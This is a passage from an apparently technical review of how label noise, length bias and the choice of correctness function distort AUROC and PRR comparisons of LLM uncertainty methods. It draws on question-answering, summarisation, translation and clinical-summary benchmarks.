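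Real scorers can do worse than this. On FaithBench, FaithJudge passed 19% of unfaithful summaries and rejected 13% of consistent ones. At those error rates, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of 0.58 if 5% of the summaries were unfaithful, and 0.73 if 60% were, even if the judge's errors were random. A low AUROC on a strong model's summaries may therefore reflect errors in the labels more than a weakness in the method. Researchers can estimate such effects from a sample of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to correct a judge's average scores.

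Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reach the same result for balanced classes by a different route, as part of their case for a benchmark without labelling errors. They consider what happens when one random label flips, then add up the effect of $e$ flips among $N$ outputs. The expected change in AUROC is

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A-1|.$$

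With an AUROC of 0.85 and 10% of labels flipped, the formula gives a drop of 0.07, to 0.78. Simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% noise agree with the formula. It also shows that noise lowers the scores of the best methods most. With 10% noise, a perfect method would score 0.90, while a method no better than chance would stay at 0.50. But the proof covers only balanced classes. If 90% of the outputs were correct, the same noise would lower the perfect method's score to 0.74.

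Random errors affect the other statistics too. For yes-or-no labels, the cumulative-risk version of PRR shrinks by the same factor, $1-a-b$, because it equals twice the AUROC minus one. With graded summaries, errors that average out to zero don't change the expected quality of the summaries that remain. They do make the best possible order look better than it is, because researchers work out that order from the same faulty grades. PRR divides by the gain from the best possible order, so it falls by the same proportion for every method. (Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the analysis of PRR to future work.)

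Label noise can also make a calibrated method look overconfident. If outputs given 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers their measured accuracy to 86%.

### Errors that depend on the uncertainty score

Errors that aren't random can change AUROC more than random ones. For balanced classes with 10% of labels wrong ($e/N = 0.1$), Amit and colleagues put the largest possible change at $2e/N$, or 0.20, compared with 0.07 for random errors at an AUROC of 0.85. Even a mediocre method's AUROC can change that much if the errors fall on the outputs that affect it most.

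Shared bias is one way for this to happen. Suppose a model writes 50 short summaries and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a method that simply gives long summaries a higher uncertainty score has a true AUROC of 0.5, with ties counting as half. Compare it with a useful method that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.65:

| What the scorer does | Length-only method | Useful method |
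|---|---|---|
| Labels everything correctly | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Labels 10 correct summaries wrong, chosen at random | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Labels 10 correct long summaries wrong | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Labels every long summary wrong and every short one right | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The scorer makes ten mistakes in each of the two middle rows, but the length-only method wins when all ten fall on long summaries. Those mistakes are only noise for the useful method, which ignores length, but they bias the comparison towards the length-only method. A scorer's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a comparison is fair.

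The derivation for random errors fails here because it assumes that when both outputs in a pair are really correct, the one labelled wrong has a one-half chance of getting the higher uncertainty. In the third row, that output is always a long summary, so the length-only method gives it the higher uncertainty with a chance of 0.79, counting ties as half. Testing more summaries makes the figure of 0.62 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true value of 0.5.

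Shared bias can also hurt a method. A method that gave long summaries lower uncertainty would score 0.38 in the third row. In general, a method gains if the scorer tends to reject correct outputs that the method rates as uncertain, or to pass wrong outputs that it rates as certain. It loses if the errors run the other way. If long summaries really do contain more errors, however, a method that uses length deserves the credit it gets.

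*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compares seven uncertainty methods under accurate and inaccurate judges. The least accurate judges, with F1 scores below 0.3, barely lowered the worst method's AUROC and sometimes raised it. They also ranked that method between second and fourth instead of last. Random errors would explain the small drop in AUROC, but they wouldn't be expected to move the method up the ranking. With labels this poor, all seven methods could end up with an AUROC near 0.5 and change places by chance. However, the paper reports similar patterns when it resamples the prompts, so some errors may well have been related to the uncertainty scores.

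### Length bias in question answering

Santilli and colleagues looked for shared bias by changing only the correctness function. They used seven correctness functions, some with several cut-offs, and eight uncertainty methods. They also included two baselines that used only answer length, in tokens or characters. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in short sentences.

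They compared the correctness functions with people on 450 of Qwen2.5's answers, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The ranges in the last column come from comparing each correctness function with four human labellers in turn:

| Correctness function | Cut-off | Correlation with answer length | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
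| BERTScore F1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5 72B) | none | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |

The human labellers agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the LLM judge did about as well as another person would. ROUGE-L F1 and BERTScore F1 tended to mark longer answers wrong. The judge did not, and it agreed closely with people, so length was probably almost unrelated to correctness on these questions.

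Some uncertainty methods also depended on answer length. The probability of a whole answer had a correlation of −0.9 with its length. For semantic entropy the correlation was weak, between 0.1 and 0.3 in absolute value depending on the version.

As a result, counting tokens or characters looked competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and BERTScore-type functions but came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. The relative performance of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed a great deal. Santilli and colleagues think this may explain why sequence probability did so well in a 2023 benchmark that used ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

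Their results for probes show how bias can enter through training. They trained one set of probes on ROUGE-L labels and another on labels from the LLM judge. The ROUGE-trained probes learned to give longer answers lower confidence, with a correlation of −0.7 between confidence and length. Their confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with ROUGE-L labels but only 0.1 with the judge's labels. The judge-trained probes' scores had a correlation of 0 with length and 0.4 with the judge's labels. A test that used only ROUGE-L would have favoured the ROUGE-trained probes, which had learned its length bias.

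Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges where possible, mainly because fewer scoring errors leave less room for shared bias. ROUGE-L recall also avoids the length problem but makes more errors. The ranking of uncertainty methods was more stable under AlignScore, the LLM judge and ROUGE-L recall than under the other scoring functions. This is good evidence against using ROUGE-L F1 to compare uncertainty methods on full-sentence answers. It doesn't show that LLM judges are free of other biases, or that they would be as accurate without a short reference answer to compare with.

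### Choosing a favourable correctness function

If results depend this much on the correctness function, researchers can make a method look better by choosing the function that suits it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much better a method could look by recording how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three across their question-answering experiments. They compared each method's rate under a reference, the average over several LLM judges, with its rate under the correctness function and settings that favoured it most.

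| Method | Share of top-three places, average over judges | Share with the most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |

If the 14 methods were ranked at random, each would be in the top three 21% of the time. Perplexity goes from below that rate to well above it, and sequence probability overtakes the method that led under the reference. Only one method gains nothing.

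Choosing the best of several noisy results raises a score even if none of the correctness functions is biased, so these gains can't all be attributed to shared bias. The experiment shows that researchers could choose results this way, but it isn't evidence that they have. Still, someone who tries several correctness functions in good faith and reports the one that "works" will get some of the same advantage. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the correctness function and cut-off before seeing the results, or by reporting every version they tried.

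As an uncertainty method, answer length ranked last under the judges that Santilli and colleagues used, but it ranked in the top three in 31% of the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, even when they averaged over judges. Models that don't know an answer may ramble, so length could have been a real sign of error in some of those experiments. Without human labels, Ielanskyi and colleagues can't rule out that the judges were biased against long answers.

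They also disagree about AlignScore. Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked uncertainty methods much as their LLM judge did, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that its rankings were always unlike those of the other correctness functions. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the smaller version with its default settings and think that adjustments might have helped. AlignScore's strong agreement with people in one set of experiments therefore does not guarantee that it will work well in another.

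### Averaging over several judges

An LLM judge's verdict can change with the model, the prompt and the random choice of tokens. When researchers label each output only once, some of these chance errors will happen to favour one uncertainty method over another. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose to label all the outputs with several judges, compute the AUROC separately for each judge, and average the results:

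$$\bar A=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the AUROC under judge $k$. The uncertainty scores stay the same throughout. Their judges were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models of various sizes, with two prompts and two temperature settings.

One experiment used 14 judge calls for each output to estimate the benefit of averaging over judges. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC was as high as 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way. This is larger than many published differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain.

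These figures follow largely from the estimation method, which repeatedly draws $n$ of the 14 AUROC values at random, with replacement, and averages them. The standard deviation of the average always falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so using four judges halves it whether or not the judges make similar mistakes. A standard deviation of 0.04 with one judge would fall to 0.02 with four, 0.013 with ten and 0.011 with fourteen. The 0.04 is more informative because it shows how much one judge's verdicts can matter.

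Averaging AUROC values across judges also doesn't remove the loss caused by label noise. Suppose again that 90% of outputs are correct and each judge makes random errors on 10% of them. A method with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores about 0.67 under every judge, so its average is also about 0.67, however many judges there are. The average can still be used to rank methods, because the loss is proportionally the same for all of them, but it understates how well the method works.

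Combining the judges' labels before computing the AUROC can reduce the loss. If three judges make independent errors on 10% of the outputs, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8%, and the same method scores 0.78. With five judges, it scores 0.82. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that averaging labels is not the same as averaging AUROC values.

Neither calculation removes an error that all the judges make. The AUROC under judge $k$ can be written as

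$$A_k=A+s+d_k,$$

where $s$ is the distortion common to all the judges and $d_k$ is the part peculiar to judge $k$. Averaging makes the $d_k$ cancel out but leaves $s$ as it was. If every judge rejects the same ten correct long summaries, the majority rejects them too, and the length-only method in the earlier example still scores 0.62. Close agreement between the judges would make that wrong result look reliable.

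Ielanskyi and colleagues give an example of judges sharing an error in their tests on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can check. One of their two prompts asks whether the output means the same as the reference answer. Two texts can satisfy the same COLLIE constraints and have entirely different meanings, so this prompt leads judges to reject valid outputs. Adding more judges with the same prompt would not have helped. Only the largest judges, using the prompt that treated the reference as an example, produced a ranking of uncertainty methods at all similar to the program's. Judges that compare summaries with a single reference could have a similar problem, because a good summary may select different facts.

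Averaging judges' scores works best when the judges are likely to make different mistakes. Averaging four samples from the same model with the same prompt mostly removes sampling randomness, which had a fairly small effect in the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues. Changing the prompt had a substantial effect, and judges of similar size tended to agree with each other. Judges from several model families seem a better choice, although they may all miss the same subtle error in a summary.

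### Likely shared biases in tests on summaries

Santilli and colleagues tested only question answering, and Ielanskyi and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a correctness function only for that task. The formulas hold for any task with yes-or-no labels, but we can only infer how much shared bias affects tests on summaries. Santilli and colleagues expect similar problems with summaries because Guo and Vosoughi found that length biases summary metrics.

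Summaries vary more in length than one-sentence answers, and length biases different scorers in different directions. ROUGE recall tends to reward long summaries because they contain more of the reference's words, while ROUGE precision tends to penalise them. Sequence probability gives long summaries higher uncertainty, so it should look better under a scorer that penalises length than under one that rewards it.

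LLM judges may lose their advantage here. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, as in the earlier example, and rejects any summary with a flagged sentence will reject 57% of faithful eight-sentence summaries but only 19% of two-sentence ones. Even if its sentence-level errors are unrelated to length, it will wrongly reject longer summaries more often. This would favour sequence probability, which also tends to be lower for longer summaries.

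A length-only baseline is a simple way to check whether the automatic scorer's errors depend on length. If the baseline does well under that scorer but not on a human-labelled sample, they probably do. Researchers can also compare methods within groups of summaries of similar length, which removes most of the length effect but also removes any real information that length carries about errors in the summaries.

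**Copying from the source.** A model usually gives high probability to words it copies from the source, so copied summaries tend to have low uncertainty. Overlap and entailment scorers also match these summaries to the source easily. Part of the resulting link between low uncertainty and high scores is real, because copied sentences are rarely unfaithful. The bias comes from faithful summaries that use different words. If the model is less certain of its wording and the scorer fails to recognise the paraphrase, the uncertainty method gets credit for predicting an error that isn't there. Santilli and colleagues suggest a similar effect in question answering, where rare words may raise the uncertainty score and reduce overlap with the reference. The share of a summary's words copied from the source would be a useful second baseline alongside length.

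Semantic entropy can look better than it is if a test uses the same natural language inference (NLI) model to compute it and to score faithfulness. Suppose the model doesn't recognise that "a dozen patients" and "12 patients" mean the same. Semantic entropy will put faithful summaries with these two wordings in different groups, which raises the uncertainty score. The scorer may then reject one of the summaries because it can't find support for it in the source. Semantic entropy then appears to have predicted an error, but the summary is faithful and both mistakes come from the same weakness in the model. Using a different NLI model for scoring should reduce the problem, though models trained on the same data may share the weakness. AlignScore, for example, was trained partly on NLI data.

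**The same model as writer and judge.** If researchers use the same model and prompt for P(True) and for the correctness labels, and count an output as correct when the model gives "True" a probability above 0.5, P(True) will have an AUROC of 1 whatever the quality of the summaries. Using similar models can cause a milder version of this problem. If a model misreads a sentence in the source, it may write an incorrect summary, rate it as true, and accept the error as the judge.

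Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect the effect to be limited because judges rarely make mistakes on short answers. Their own data partly support this. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, agreed with human labellers almost as well as they agreed with each other, even though the answers came from a model in the same family, Qwen2.5 7B. But that judge had a short reference answer to compare with. A judge that has to find errors by reading a long source makes more mistakes, so it offers less protection against this risk.

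Trained probes need different judges for their training and test labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) labels the training answers with Qwen2.5 32B and the test answers with Llama 3.1 70B. The paper says this removes any dependency between the two sets of labels "by construction". That claim is too strong, because two judges can make the same mistake, for example if the reference answer is wrong or both accept a plausible claim that the source doesn't support.

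## What tests on summarisation and translation have found

In most published tests, uncertainty methods do much worse on summaries than on short questions, and their ranking depends heavily on the correctness function. They do better on translation than on summaries, but worse than on short questions.

Early studies of selective prediction for summaries, including several cited by He and colleagues, usually relied on one or two quality scores. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021) ran a summarisation model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and used BLEU to measure how much the summaries differed. *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compared uncertainty methods using only ROUGE.

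Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, improved the density-based method that uses Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a text is from the training data that accounts for the data's spread in each direction. They subtracted the text's Mahalanobis distance from a large general collection of texts, so that a text isn't flagged merely because it is unusual in general. When Vashurin and colleagues later tested this version on the one-sentence news summaries of XSum, its PRR was between 0.05 and 0.11. The articles came from the same dataset as the training texts, so the test offered little opportunity to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is what the method does best.

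### One method under many quality scores

He et al. ran the broadest test of how the choice of quality score affects the result. They used 14 uncertainty methods, 31 quality scores and three summarisation models. They ran nine of the methods on BART, a small model from 2019, and six on Llama 2. On GPT-3.5, whose internals are not public, they ran the four that need only the generated text.

The main experiments used 11,334 articles from XSum, which have one-sentence summaries, and 1,906 emails from the AESLC dataset, where the subject line serves as the summary. Some of the 31 scores measure coherence between sentences, so they are poorly suited to summaries this short.

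The table shows the PRR of one method, sequence probability, under some of these scores. UniEval is a trained model that grades a text by answering yes-or-no questions about it.

| Quality score | AESLC, Llama 2 | XSum, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| UniEval, consistency | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency, given the reference | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency, given the source | 0.10 | −0.03 |
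| Mean of all 31 scores | −0.05 | 0.08 |

On the emails, sequence probability appears modestly useful under ROUGE-L, but worse than withholding summaries at random when GPT-3.5 rates consistency with the reference subject line. Its PRR is −0.25 in that case, but 0.10 when GPT-3.5 is asked the same question and given the email instead of the reference. The gap is wider for BART on XSum, where sequence probability has a PRR of 0.72 under UniEval's consistency score and −0.10 under ROUGE-L.

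None of the methods did well on average. On Llama 2's subject lines, the Mahalanobis distance did best of the six, with a mean PRR of 0.12, and P(True) did worst, with −0.13. Across all the experiments on emails and news articles, the highest mean for any method was 0.14. These means are hard to interpret because 20 of the 31 scores come from GPT-3.5 and the mean combines faithfulness with fluency and relevance. A method that predicted unfaithful summaries perfectly but nothing else could still have a low mean.

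He et al. also compare whole rankings. On GPT-3.5's XSum summaries, the four uncertainty methods rank in exactly opposite orders under ROUGE-L and one of the GPT-3.5 scores. Four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, so chance alone would produce about four exact reversals among the roughly 100 pairs of scores compared.

Some of the reported PRR values are also impossible under the formula that He and colleagues publish. The lowest possible score is −1, for a method that puts the outputs in exactly the wrong order, but they report −1.10 for P(True) on XSum under UniEval's coherence score and −1.12 in another experiment. Their worked example also puts four outputs in the wrong order, starting with the one that the uncertainty method rated second most uncertain. The experiments may have used another version of PRR that allows values below −1, or the code may contain an ordering mistake. He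 and colleagues released the scores for individual summaries, so readers who need exact values can recompute them. The quality scores disagree so much that this problem is unlikely to explain every reversal, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

### A hundred summaries with human labels

For a comparison with human judgement, He and colleagues used 100 dialogue summaries from TofuEval, where annotators had marked seven types of error, including information from outside the source, wrong inferences, and opinions presented as facts. For each type, a summary's quality is one minus the share of its words affected by that error.

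| Method | Mean PRR, human labels | Mean PRR, automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Number of meanings | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Eccentricity | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The last two methods build a graph of how similar the samples are. Eccentricity measures how far the samples lie from their common centre, and the sum of eigenvalues estimates, on a continuous scale, how many distinct meanings the samples contain.

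Only word overlap beat random order on average. All four methods had positive PRRs, between 0.16 and 0.31, for errors that add information from outside the source. This is encouraging because that type of error is closest to the usual idea of a hallucination. Of the 28 combinations of method and error type, 15 had positive PRRs, about as many as one would expect if the methods didn't work. But 100 summaries are too few for a firm conclusion, especially about rare types of error, which count as much in the mean as common ones.

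The automatic scores did even worse. He et al. used the negative of each quality score as an uncertainty score and tested whether it predicted the human labels. All 15 scores had a negative mean PRR, from −0.05 to −0.26. It is surprising that all were negative, because some of them are meant to detect unsupported content. Many of the scores are related, so they may have failed on the same few summaries.

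He and colleagues write in their introduction that automatic scores can identify the best uncertainty method and save the cost of human labels, but they report in their list of findings that the resulting ranking is inconsistent with the human one. The table gives some support to both statements, since word overlap ranks first in both columns but the methods in third and fourth place swap.

Agreement on the best method is weak evidence, since with four candidates it would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The agreement also depends on averaging the scores. Word overlap comes first on 8 of the 15 individual automatic scores, and the number of meanings comes first on six others (SummaC and all five UniEval scores). A researcher who had picked one score in advance would have had about an even chance of finding the method that did best under human labels.

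Other limits apply to the whole study. He and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of cost, and all three summarisation models are now old. They also report a temperature of 0, which normally makes repeated outputs almost identical. If they used that setting for the samples as well as the main summaries, the methods that compare samples had very little variation to measure.

He et al. recommend testing with several quality scores that don't correlate with one another, to guard against conclusions that hold under only one score. But scores can be uncorrelated because they measure different properties or because one of them is mostly noise, and adding more of them then makes the average harder to interpret. A researcher who cares about faithfulness needs a score that has been shown to track human labels of faithfulness.

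### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues tested about 30 methods with the same software and models on question answering, translation and summarisation. The translation datasets, WMT14 and WMT19, are from yearly machine translation shared tasks and cover French to English and German to English. The summaries are again from XSum. They used up to 2,000 inputs from most datasets and two models without instruction tuning, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. They computed PRR from the mean quality of the remaining outputs, withholding at most 50% of outputs, so the values are not comparable with those of He and colleagues.

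Each cell in the table gives the PRR for Stable LM, then for Mistral. COMET is a translation score from a model trained on human ratings.

| Method | TriviaQA, AlignScore | German–English, COMET | German–English, AlignScore | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.12 | −0.24 / 0.06 | −0.09 / 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.20 / −0.19 | 0.02 / −0.15 |
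| Mean token entropy | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.07 | −0.41 / −0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| SAR | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
| DegMat, entailment | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Conditional PMI | −0.20 / −0.15 | −0.20 / −0.11 | −0.05 / −0.03 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.28 |

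Mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over each token. SAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning and to samples that resemble the others. DegMat averages the similarity between all pairs of samples, here measured by how strongly one entails the other. Conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information) compares a token's probability with and without the source, to catch text the model would have written anyway.

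Plain sequence probability was among the best methods on question answering, with a mean PRR of 0.43 for one model and 0.48 for the other, but on XSum it was close to random order or worse. Methods that compare samples did better on XSum, though even the best of them reached only about half their PRR on TriviaQA. The large exception was conditional PMI, which had a PRR of 0.61 with Stable LM when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L. That figure fell to 0.04 under AlignScore, and Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the high score reflects the weakness of ROUGE-L as a measure of summary quality.

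AlignScore rated almost every summary in this dataset as very bad. Vashurin and colleagues used it to compare summaries with the reference, and the mean score was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the same models on translation. The PRR therefore depended on whether a method could find the few summaries that scored higher. If 60 of Stable LM's 2,000 summaries scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the standard error of a PRR near 0.3 would be about 0.14, whereas the published margins are 0.01 or less. A difference of 0.10 between two methods in that column may be due to chance.

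Users would also gain very little. Withholding the lowest-scoring half of Stable LM's summaries could at most double the mean score, from 0.03 to 0.06.

Vashurin and colleagues recommend methods that compare samples for longer outputs, based partly on results pooled across all tasks and broken down by output length. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability has a PRR of 0.71 and DegMat, which compares samples, has 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, sequence probability falls to 0.26 while DegMat stays at 0.63. However, on individual translation and summarisation datasets, DegMat never gets above 0.31 when outputs are scored with AlignScore, as they are in this breakdown. On a set of maths problems with long answers, it reaches only 0.27 for one model and 0.34 for the other. The likely reason is that a method can also raise its PRR on the pooled data by telling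 the datasets apart. Samples probably vary more for summaries, which nearly all have low AlignScores, than for translations, which mostly have high ones. DegMat can then rank a typical translation above a typical summary without being able to tell a good summary from a bad one.

### Translation as an intermediate case

Translation researchers studied this problem as "quality estimation" before chat models existed. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposed several scores that are now standard. One is the average word overlap between sampled outputs, which did best when judged against human labels in the test on dialogue summaries.

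Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, estimated the entropy of whole outputs by drawing $K$ samples and averaging their negative log-probabilities,

$$U(x)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\big(y^{(k)}\mid x\big).$$

Semantic entropy later added the grouping by meaning. PRR is older still and comes from work on the automatic assessment of spoken language.

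In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, the reference translations average 33 tokens and the XSum reference summaries 30, so output length can't explain the difference in PRR between translation and summarisation. The sources differ much more in length, with about 50 tokens for a sentence to translate and 544 for an article to summarise. A translation has to convey everything in its source, while a summary includes only a small, chosen part, so variation between samples is more likely to indicate a problem in a translation than in a summary.

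The results still depend on the correctness function. Under COMET, most of the better methods have PRRs between 0.3 and 0.5 on both language pairs. Under AlignScore, PRRs for the same translations are much lower, and different methods rank highest. For Stable LM on German to English, sequence probability and SAR tie for best under COMET, while DegMat is best under AlignScore.

DegMat comes in two versions that show how this can happen. One measures the similarity of samples by entailment and the other by shared words:

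| Version of DegMat (German–English) | COMET | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.41 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| Shared words | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.10 / 0.12 |

The shared-words version does better under COMET for both models, but under AlignScore the entailment version has more than twice the PRR of the shared-words version. This could be because AlignScore and the entailment version share a bias, since AlignScore's training data includes entailment examples. Alternatively, AlignScore may react more to changes of meaning and COMET more to awkward wording, so that each version predicts the kind of error it is suited to. Human labels that separate errors of meaning from errors of style would settle the question.

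The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of method. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) tests each method on greedy outputs, where the model takes the most probable token at each step, and on the most probable of several random samples. For Mistral's translations, the PRR of perplexity is 0.43 with greedy outputs and 0.69 with the most probable sample. One possible reason is that random sampling sometimes produces a very bad translation that has a low probability, which makes it easy to detect. A test on sampled outputs can therefore make a method look better than it would be in a system that always uses greedy outputs.

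### Scoring against the source

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* also proposes a method, CoCoA, that multiplies two scores. The first is an ordinary probability-based score for the output $y_*$. The second is the average difference in meaning between that output and $M$ samples:

$$u_{\text{CoCoA}}=u_{\text{info}}\cdot\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1-g(y_*,y^{(i)})\big),$$

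where $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Unlike semantic entropy, this asks how typical one particular output is, not how much all the samples vary. In tests on greedy outputs, the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B were as follows:

| Method | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.41 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.29 / 0.20 |
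| Perplexity | 0.38 / 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.16 |
| SAR | 0.41 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.14 |
| CoCoA, with sequence probability | 0.45 / 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.26 |

CoCoA improves on sequence probability in every column, by 0.11 to 0.15 on translation but only 0.04 to 0.06 on summaries. This difference would be expected if variation between samples is less informative for summaries.

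The results in the summaries column contradict those from LM-Polygraph. Both tests use XSum, AlignScore and a Mistral 7B model without instruction tuning, and the later test follows the LM-Polygraph prompts. Semantic entropy scores 0.28 in the LM-Polygraph test but 0.01 in the later one, while sequence probability scores 0.06 and 0.29 respectively. The most obvious difference between the tests is that the later one compares each summary with the article instead of the reference summary.

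Copying from the article would explain both results. Copied text tends to have low uncertainty and agrees with the article, but a one-sentence reference probably doesn't contain the same details. Summaries with low uncertainty would then score high against the article and low against the reference. Chance and other differences between the two tests may also have contributed. Scoring the same summaries against both the article and the reference would show how much the comparison text matters.

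Even papers that appear to use the same test may therefore measure different things. The newer ones choose as follows:

| Source | Summaries | Correctness function for summaries | Correctness function for translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues | XSum | ROUGE-L and AlignScore, against the reference | COMET and AlignScore |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* | XSum | AlignScore, against the source | COMET |
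| *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) | XSum | AlignScore, against the source | COMET |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) | XSum, SAMSum | ROUGE, plus FactCC for hallucinations on XSum | BLEU, chrF, COMET and LaBSE |

SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, and FactCC is an older trained model that checks a summary against its source. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* mainly uses uncertainty to choose better outputs, but it also tests selective prediction.

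*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which aims to make uncertainty scores independent of output length, also uses XSum, as do the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The field's conclusions about summaries therefore depend heavily on one-sentence summaries of BBC news. A method that works on them might fail on a page-long summary of a medical record, where a single wrong number can be hard to spot among twenty correct sentences.

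### Clinical summaries

*Confidence Is Not Probability* (July 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to real use with 500 summarisation tasks based on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Four open models (Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B) wrote 2,000 summaries in total. An OpenAI model, which the preprint calls Codex-GPT-5, labelled the summaries, and two physicians checked 200 of them.

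The preprint's method, ClinTrust, uses 26 features to predict whether a summary is reliable. Some check the summary for coverage, factual consistency and correct numbers, while others measure entailment, similarity of meaning or agreement between samples. ClinTrust had an AUROC of 0.846 against the judge's labels and 0.695 (95% interval 0.619 to 0.768) against the physicians' labels. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.583 and BERTScore 0.607.

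ClinTrust's advantage over token probability is plausible, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong dose or date, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. If the 0.583 comes from the judge's labels, it should be compared with 0.846, and the gap might be much smaller with physicians' labels. ClinTrust also uses far more information than token probability. Many of its features are checks like those a correctness function makes, so the result is better evidence about verification than about whether a model's own uncertainty is useful.

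The judges disagreed sharply. Codex-GPT-5 labelled 93.4% of summaries problematic, the physicians 59.5%, and Phi-4, used as a second automatic judge, 10.5%. Agreement between pairs of judges was close to chance, with kappas from 0.009 to 0.151.

These kappas could hardly have been higher, though. If one judge rejects 93.4% of a set of summaries and another rejects 10.5%, they can agree on at most 17.1% of them, and chance alone would give 15.7%. The highest possible kappa is

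$$\frac{0.171-0.157}{1-0.157}\approx0.02.$$

By the same calculation, the physicians' kappa could be at most 0.19 with Codex-GPT-5 and 0.15 with Phi-4, assuming the percentages hold for the same summaries. The physicians and the two models could have ranked the summaries in the same order and still had very low kappas, because each used a different threshold for "problematic". Each physician found only one summary in 200 fully trustworthy, yet about 40% of the summaries did not count as problematic, so many must have fallen in between.

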